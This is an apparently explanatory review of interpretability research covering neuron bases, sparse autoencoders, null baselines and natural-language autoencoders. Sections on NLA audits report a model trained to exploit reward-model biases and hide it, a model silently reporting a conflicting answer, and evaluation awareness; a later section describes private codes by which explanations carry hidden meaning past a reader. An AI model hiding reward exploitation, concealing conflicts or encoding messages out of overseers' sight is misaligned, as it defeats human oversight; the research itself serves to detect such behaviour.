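Cammarata also reinterprets a famous piece of evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where information about cars seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, which they interpreted as a way of storing the information for later. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads it. That weakens this example but leaves open how common superposition is in language models.

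Other recent work partly supports the case for neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This is a single job, but the neuron appears to have two unrelated ones when judged only by the texts that activate it, and an automated description of those texts does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a single neuron rarely explains a fact.

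Neurons have also been useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

The strongest reason for doubt is that an exact account in terms of neurons is far too long to read. A short account has to leave out most neurons, which brings the error back in another form. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, that neurons are sparse enough for a short account to work. They tested a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the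 loss by 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this sparsity result comes from a single model, and repeated the test on 23 others of up to 35 billion parameters with the same limit on added loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold between the smallest and the largest. A complete account of one token therefore gets longer with scale, even if every neuron in it has a clear label.

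Ameisen and colleagues had also compared transcoders with neurons in 2025, keeping only neurons above a threshold. Transcoders did substantially better on all their measures, so avoiding reconstruction error is not enough to make neurons the better summary. The comparison doesn't settle which is better, because it used a small model and Cammarata says that interpretability tools have improved since.

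The labels may also depend on the texts that researchers use to find them, as they did for neurons in BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for Goodfire's neuron descriptions to be tested on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The disguised password request would be a good test case. A neuron-based account of that refusal would have no error nodes, but labels based on ordinary text could still be wrong about what the neurons do when the words are scrambled.

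## Whether the scores can tell a real finding from nothing

A high score for a latent's label or an SAE's reconstruction is evidence only if the score would have been lower with nothing to find. Bayes's rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{nothing}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{nothing})}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{nothing})}$$

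Suppose an analysis is equally likely to have found something real or nothing real, and 90% of real findings score above 0.85. If only 10% of analyses that found nothing real score that high, a score above 0.85 raises the odds of a real finding to 9 to 1. If 80% of them do, the odds are only 9 to 8, and the reader has learned almost nothing from the score. Researchers can estimate how often analyses that found nothing real score this high by using a null baseline, for example by running the same analysis on a network with random parameters.

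The best-known early use of this check was on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a model's answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that Adebayo and colleagues randomized the models' weights in 2018 and found that the maps could still look plausible. A map that mostly traces the outlines in a photograph will look sensible whatever the model has learned.

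### Random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same check on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of the same models. The first replaced every parameter with random noise of the same mean and variance. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers a model first uses to represent each token. The third used the parameters from before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of every embedding, so that the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

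A language model then wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE. Each label was scored by how well a language model could use it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. In the smallest models, the random versions had lower label scores than the trained ones, and earlier work had found a clear gap in one-layer transformers, so label scores can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones.

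These results mean that a good average label score isn't evidence that the latents reflect anything the model learned. The labels may still be correct. A random network gives each word its own pattern of activation, so a latent can respond to a single word, and a label naming that word would be accurate. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may describe such a network faithfully. It would be wrong, though, to present the label as a discovery about what training produced.

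They also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones, where latents mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't show abstraction, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. Still, an accurate label is better evidence of learning when the latent's activation is also spread over many tokens.

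### Partly random autoencoders

Another way to build a null baseline is to keep the trained model but stop the SAE from learning properly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after testing SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each artificial activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

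The most common features appeared in about one activation in 16, and the rarest appeared in about one in 300,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features.

The chosen frequencies explain much of this. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of feature activity, so an SAE can explain most of the variance without learning the rest. But rarity isn't the only problem. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200) and still explained about 67% of the variance.

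Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with three partly random kinds:

- A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to the starting direction is at least 0.8.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which activations each latent responds to, and learns the thresholds and directions.

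They report that these baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on interpretability (how well labels predict when latents are active), 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. An editing test might copy latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at keeping the other facts unchanged.

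No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, as the full results for BatchTopK show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, best latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
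| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

"Match" is therefore too strong. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The remaining comparisons don't show that the two kinds are equal, because each condition had only three runs.

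A more basic objection is that every baseline still learns something. With a frozen decoder, training still determines when each latent is active, and labels and probes depend on that. The decoder's random directions were also drawn from a distribution fitted to real activations, and probing accuracy was lower (0.669) when they were not.

The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom. Since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, a latent can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a feature by combining 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of the feature's direction. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but that doesn't rule out a useful partial match. However, tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to about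 0.31, and the probing score fell only to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681.

An edit that changes nothing still gets an editing score of about 0.5, because it fails completely on the target fact but leaves the other facts intact. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and its probe did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, close to the trained SAE's 0.527. Since both scores are near 0.5, they mostly show that neither SAE can edit well. The soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.728 on Gemma is well above 0.5 and harder to dismiss.

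Sparse probing can also score well by luck, because it picks the best of 73,728 latents. If one latent in 10,000 tracks a concept by chance, a dictionary of that size will contain about seven. These baselines show that high scores don't require well-learned directions, but not that trained SAEs have learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

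### Different runs, different latents

If a latent represents something in the model, it should ideally reappear when the SAE is retrained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, then paired their latents to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its partner's. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more consistent across starting values than TopK SAEs.

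Many unshared latents look good. One latent's label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865, although its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations but doesn't give a complete list of the model's features. A reader who sees only the latents from one run can't tell which of them another run would have replaced.

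In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or almost none. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, well above the earlier figures, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and the comparison used only decoder directions. Removing a set of stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which often responded to fragments of words.

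The unstable latents weren't pure noise, because together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

Each set consists of three directions at right angles, and both can describe any activation with three entries. But the highest cosine similarity between the sets is 0.67, so none of the latents match at a threshold of 0.7. In such a case, a claim is reproducible only if it is about the three-dimensional space rather than one latent. A reproducible claim can still be false, since an artifact of the training data could also recur in every run.

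### Checking the benchmark itself

SAE developers choose between designs by comparing scores on SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026) asked in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* whether those scores stay the same when the test is repeated, improve as an SAE trains, and agree with the truth on artificial data.

Two tests did especially badly, and Chanin recommends using neither. Spurious correlation removal starts from a deliberately biased probe, such as one that confuses a profession with a gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the latents linked to the irrelevant property. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether related probes still work. When the tests ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. On artificial data, the standard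 version of the bias test ranked an SAE built from the true features below 11 of 35 trained ones.

The other tests are better but often too noisy for the comparisons that developers make. On an SAE for the layer of Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues used, scores from two single runs of the default one-latent probing test had to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the 0.029 gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. Averaging three runs makes that gap somewhat more trustworthy, but the test is poorly suited to deciding whether the two are equal.

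Chanin also compared four variants of one SAE design, training each three times. Only seven of 34 scores could separate the variants from noise with confidence, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. The most reliable of the other three was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

On artificial data, sparse probing scores generally rose with the similarity between latents and true features, which gives the method some support. But the scores reached a ceiling with 16 latents, where accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, while average similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Those similarities suggest that these SAEs learned more than the 7% to 9% recovery in the other experiment would imply, though the measures and the data differ. Most of the audit used a single language model, so other models could give different results.

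### Explanations as estimates

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests where no real effect exists produce about 50 false positives.

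*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions $q$ the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{model's answer to }q,\ \text{answer that }e\text{ gives})\big]$$

For refusal, the questions could be whether the model still refuses each of 500 prompts after an ablation, the allowed explanations could be single directions, and $D$ could be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The researcher reports the error with its uncertainty and tests the explanation against rival hypotheses, such as a random network or a partly trained one. If $b$ of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

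$$p=\frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

Even 20 random networks are enough to reach significance at the 5% level, because the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes, much as control tasks do. A probe for the sentiment of film reviews easily beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but it didn't significantly beat probes on 100 random versions of the network at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers. The test measures how much the trained layers add, so layers that fail it may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

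The choice of baseline determines what a result means. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and probes on activations that had passed through random layers still explained about 38%. Probes on the trained final layers did significantly better than those on the random ones. If the only baseline had been guessing, the layers would have seemed to add geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

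### Two circuits that fit equally well

A null baseline can rule out an explanation that would fit anything, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained model. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning the evidence doesn't determine a unique answer. In the paper's small example, an input $X$ is 0 or 1, two components $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The usual circuit test sets everything outside the proposed circuit to 0 and checks the output.

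| Proposed circuit | Correct output after ablating the rest? | Correct prediction when $A$ is forced to 1? | Correct prediction when $B$ is forced to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | Yes | Yes | No |
| $B$ only | Yes | No | Yes |
| $A$ and $B$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three circuits pass the usual test perfectly. Preferring the smallest doesn't single out one circuit, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help either. A researcher who found only $A$ could publish it with a perfect score, and another could do the same with $B$.

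Forcing one component to 1 while the input is 0 resolves the ambiguity. The real output becomes 1, but a circuit without that component still predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components passes every test. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, so the paper recommends reporting all that remain. Before these interventions, the correct report would be that either component is sufficient and the evidence doesn't show which of them the model uses.

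### Whether autoencoders are useful anyway

Defenders of SAEs can answer that latents should be judged by whether they help with a task, and some results are positive. Heap and colleagues note that Karvonen and colleagues had found SAEs considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, so those SAEs passed a null test. Karvonen and colleagues also used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in its code. According to *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the SAEs were Pareto-optimal on that task, meaning that no method in the comparison beat them on one goal without doing worse on another.

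AxBench itself was much less favorable to SAEs. Its main test steers a model toward a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the model follows an unrelated instruction. A language model rates the output from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0. Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than the simple method of subtracting average activations, both for steering and for detecting concepts.

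Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that AxBench's labels, which a language model wrote for each latent, were partly to blame. They instead matched latents to the tags users gave their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, keeping latents that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. They also screened the latents for their effect on the model's output and chose a steering strength for each one. On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA, a low-rank fine-tuning method, had in AxBench, although it stayed below prompting.

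This is only a partial rebuttal. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on those in the original benchmark. The LoRA score came from the old concepts, so LoRA might also have scored higher on the new ones. The method also needs labeled posts, which gives up much of an SAE's advantage of suggesting concepts nobody thought to look for.

The screening step made little difference. Latents selected only because they were active on posts with a certain tag usually steered the model toward that topic, so the tags described their effects as well as their activity. Jørgensen and Hansen could test how much this depends on what the SAE learned by running the three partly random SAEs through the same procedure. If those steered equally well, the result would be due mostly to the labeled posts.

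## Explanations written in words

The labels on neurons and latents are short explanations too, and a language model usually writes them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2, along with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

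### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label is too broad if it covers texts that do not activate the neuron, and too narrow if it misses texts that do. A single correlation doesn't show which mistake a label makes. Suppose a neuron is active on all twentieth-century years, which make up 10% of the tokens in a test set. A label that covers only half of these years, such as "years after 1950", has a correlation of 0.69 with the neuron's activity. If the label "years" covers all of them and an equal number of other years, its correlation is 0.67.

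Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether a neuron is active on all the texts that fit its label and only on those. They also intervened on the neuron to see whether it affected how the model handled the concept in the label. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind their labels implied. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that Bills and colleagues had warned of a related problem with their own score, which doesn't distinguish a label that describes what a neuron does from one that describes something correlated with it.

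The research group EleutherAI ran a more demanding test on an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The SAE has about 131,000 latents, around 50 of which are active at a time. A language model had to work out from the labels alone which latents were active on a given token. It found 42% of the active latents when the labels came from examples with a range of activation strengths, but only 34% when they came from the strongest examples. This suggests that labels based on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow.

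The language model also ruled out about 90% of the inactive latents, but the 10% it failed to rule out come to some 13,000 latents, compared with about 21 active ones it identified correctly. Even when EleutherAI told the language model which latents were active, its predictions of their strength correlated with the real values at only 0.1 to 0.2. Labels like these can help a person search a dictionary, but they can't replace the SAE.

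### How a natural-language autoencoder works

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation at one layer and one token, whereas a label describes one neuron or latent across many texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding. It then writes an explanation of four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation came from. It reads the explanation without seeing the activation, and a final linear step turns its own activation on the last token into a guess at the original. If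 $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2,\qquad z\sim V(h)$$

where $h$ is an activation, rescaled to length 1, and $z$ is an explanation that the verbalizer writes for it.

Untrained copies don't work, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and describes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbalizer learns to produce this description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. After this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Claude's descriptions are guesses based on the text, because it isn't given the activations.

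In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to the best reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start, but no part of the objective rewards an explanation for being true. By the end of training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached a variance explained of 0.6 to 0.8.

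### What NLAs have found in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned the other language well before the model wrote in it, and often before the prompt gave any plausible hint of it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language.

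In another case, a rigged tool answered an arithmetic problem with 492 instead of 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

NLAs also allow a new kind of steering. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", although they put the success rate at only about 50%. In a second experiment, they changed "even is rewarded" to "even is penalized", and the model gave more odd numbers. They take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief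 about the reward. The experiment shows that the model's internal state affects the answer, but it doesn't establish that the state is a belief. Šekrst and Geld object that the steering direction contains the content of the edit, so the model might be responding as it would to a new instruction.

A similar doubt applies to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of it in NLA explanations of 50 tokens from each response. They found signs in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was low in ordinary use. It rose when they steered the model toward awareness, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. This is good evidence that the NLA detects something that distinguishes tests from ordinary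 use. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a representation of artificial-sounding prompts could produce the same results.

The best evidence that NLAs are useful comes from an auditing benchmark. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on text about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Developers had then trained it to exploit those biases and hide this. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the target had learned about the biases. Auditors with an NLA could do this without access to the target's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had widened the grading rule to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which probably helped the NLA. But SAEs also provide such evidence and did not reliably improve the success rate.

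NLAs have done less well at explaining behavior that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising responses to real prompts and measured which prompt changes made them disappear. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named `a` and `b`. An AI model then predicted whether a change would affect the behavior. NLAs did not make its predictions more accurate, and neither did SAEs or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

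The NLA explanations nearly always described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behavior. But they included the causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier to find because they show up as concepts that don't belong in the prompt, such as an Oxford study in the explanation of a recipe. They also report that Claude Opus could guess the causes in the original paper's case studies from a description of the behavior alone. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence for NLAs than those case studies.

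### Right themes and wrong details

NLA explanations often include false statements about the text, which researchers call confabulations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a performer called Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was right that the sentence was about someone's real name, but it gave that name first as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell.

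Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in the Opus 4.6 NLA. The text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about a named person or thing, and 24% of claims about other details. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes, give repeated claims more weight, and check important findings with other methods. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, is less cautious, describing the method as one that "does speak for itself".

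The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the Claude NLAs trained. But when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, that share was between 76% and 93%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Claude, because the models and judges were different and an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Still, the rate of false claims may not stay flat for other models.

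Explanations with this many errors can still be useful. A judge who saw only the explanations from the four released NLAs picked the real continuation of the text out of ten options 97% to 99% of the time. But a reader who believes each sentence in the explanations will often be wrong.

### Why a false detail can cost nothing

The reconstruction score compares two activations and never compares the explanation with the text. If the reconstructor gives the same activation for two explanations, so that $R(z_1)=R(z_2)$, then

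$$\|h-R(z_1)\|^2=\|h-R(z_2)\|^2$$

and both explanations get the same score, even if one is true and the other false.

Suppose an activation is (0.8, 0.6, 0), where the first entry stands for Korean history and the second for court politics. "A Korean court under King Jungjong" and "A Korean court under King Sejong" might both lead to the reconstruction (0.6, 0.8, 0), with an error of 0.08. If the text is about Jungjong, the second explanation is false but has the same error as the first. A false detail can even lower the error. If adding "and his many wars" moved the reconstruction to (0.8, 0.6, 0), the error would fall to 0, even if the text mentioned no war.

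Šekrst and Geld describe this as the difference between identifying a state and saying what it does. An explanation might include two claims: that an activation occurs around words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second with a false account of the model's purpose could have little effect on the score, even though an overseer would care about that claim most.

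Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested how accurate an NLA's explanations must be for it to score well. Researchers gave an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B a warm start using deliberately false statements that Claude had written about each text. Reinforcement learning then raised its variance explained to 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal start. But only 0.7% of its claims were "plausible", meaning true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's share had been 21% after its warm start, before reinforcement learning reduced it.

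A few accurate words may account for much of the 0.68 score. Claude's false statements usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the part of each explanation about the last token reached 0.67. Training does remove some kinds of bad text. When the researchers added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start explanation, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false detail that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so there is no similar pressure to remove it.

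The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions. But if the reconstructor guesses left, the squared error is 0 when the activation points left and 4 when it points right, for an average of 2. Any guess of length 1 has the same average error without the explanation, so the explanation doesn't improve the score.

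To fix this, they give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and reward explanations that help it remove the noise. In the example, "horizontal" now helps because it rules out a vertical direction that the noisy copy leaves possible. This change lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims in the three models from 78–84% under ordinary training to 61–73%. The explanations remained about as useful, but most of their claims still lack support in the text.

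### Which claims affect the reconstruction

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how often making a claim false barely changes the reconstruction score in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model replaced one specific claim in an explanation with a false alternative and left the rest unchanged. Dingeto counted the reconstruction as depending on that claim if the score fell by more than 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original explanations scored 0.84 on average, but the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested, or 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02.

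The 2% is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control, it detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to contain. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5%, although the control used a somewhat different procedure. A claim can also be true even if the reconstruction doesn't depend on it.

Dingeto then altered whole explanations to see what the score does depend on.

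| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide content words | 0.04 |

The score holds up when an explanation is reworded but falls when the words that carry its meaning are removed. Together with the small effect of changing single claims, this suggests that the score mostly reflects the gist. One reason may be that the activation doesn't contain the details. Probes recovered specific facts from single activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist. The verbalizer's input therefore often lacks the details, but its training doesn't teach it to leave them out of the explanation.

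These results fit with a test in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims instead of changing them. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. But the differences were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any particular claim.

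### Private codes

The reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. Dingeto studied this with small transformers trained on made-up stories, each of which filled a fixed template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA read an activation from a point after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending. The next table shows the result for one story, where the explanation scored 0.94.

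| Part of the story | Truth | Explanation | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three of the false words and hardly at all on the true name. This can happen because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together. If the verbalizer tends to write "mirror" when the object is a compass, the reconstructor can learn to map "mirror" to "compass", and the pair scores well even though the sentence is false. Dingeto calls this a private code. The activity had not yet appeared in the story, so "paint" could not have described it, but the word could still be a code for something else.

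Such codes developed in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto confirmed that they were private by substituting a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations. In the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of claims that had an effect then fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, whereas a reconstructor that was simply worse would have weakened them too.

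This seems to contradict Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who found little evidence of hidden encoding in the Claude NLAs. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French only slightly lowered the variance explained, and this drop did not grow during training. But these tests are better at detecting information hidden in the wording or order than codes that substitute one meaning for another. A code that uses "mirror" for "compass" could survive translation, because the reconstructor may treat the French word for "mirror" the same way as the English one.

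The settings also differ. Dingeto's stories used a fixed template and small vocabularies, with at most 20 options for each part, which probably makes a code easy to learn. In the Qwen NLA, changing single claims rarely mattered, so individual details are unlikely to carry codes, though that test could miss a code spread over several claims. An NLA for Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, is more worrying. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words that its explanations attributed to the text, but only 6% of those words were there. Some may have helped because they were close in meaning to the right word, which would not require a private code. Using an independent reconstructor on the Claude NLAs would test for such codes more directly than paraphrasing does.

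### Checking one claim at a time

Since one explanation can mix true and false claims, readers need evidence for the particular claim they want to use. Claims about the input are easy to check against the text, but people usually use an NLA to learn what the model believes or intends, and those claims are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld recommend reporting the two kinds separately, along with the error rate for the claims that can be checked. They suggest treating that rate as the minimum error rate for the other claims.

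They also propose a way to check a claim about the model's processing. The researcher edits the claim and reconstructs activations from the original and edited explanations. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim, which should be marked as unverified. If it does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behavior changes as the claim predicts. Failure counts against the claim, but success is weaker evidence, for the reason Šekrst and Geld gave about the reward experiment. Comparing the result with edits that describe the same state differently, such as "the prompt looks artificial" instead of "the model believes this is a test", could help distinguish between these descriptions.

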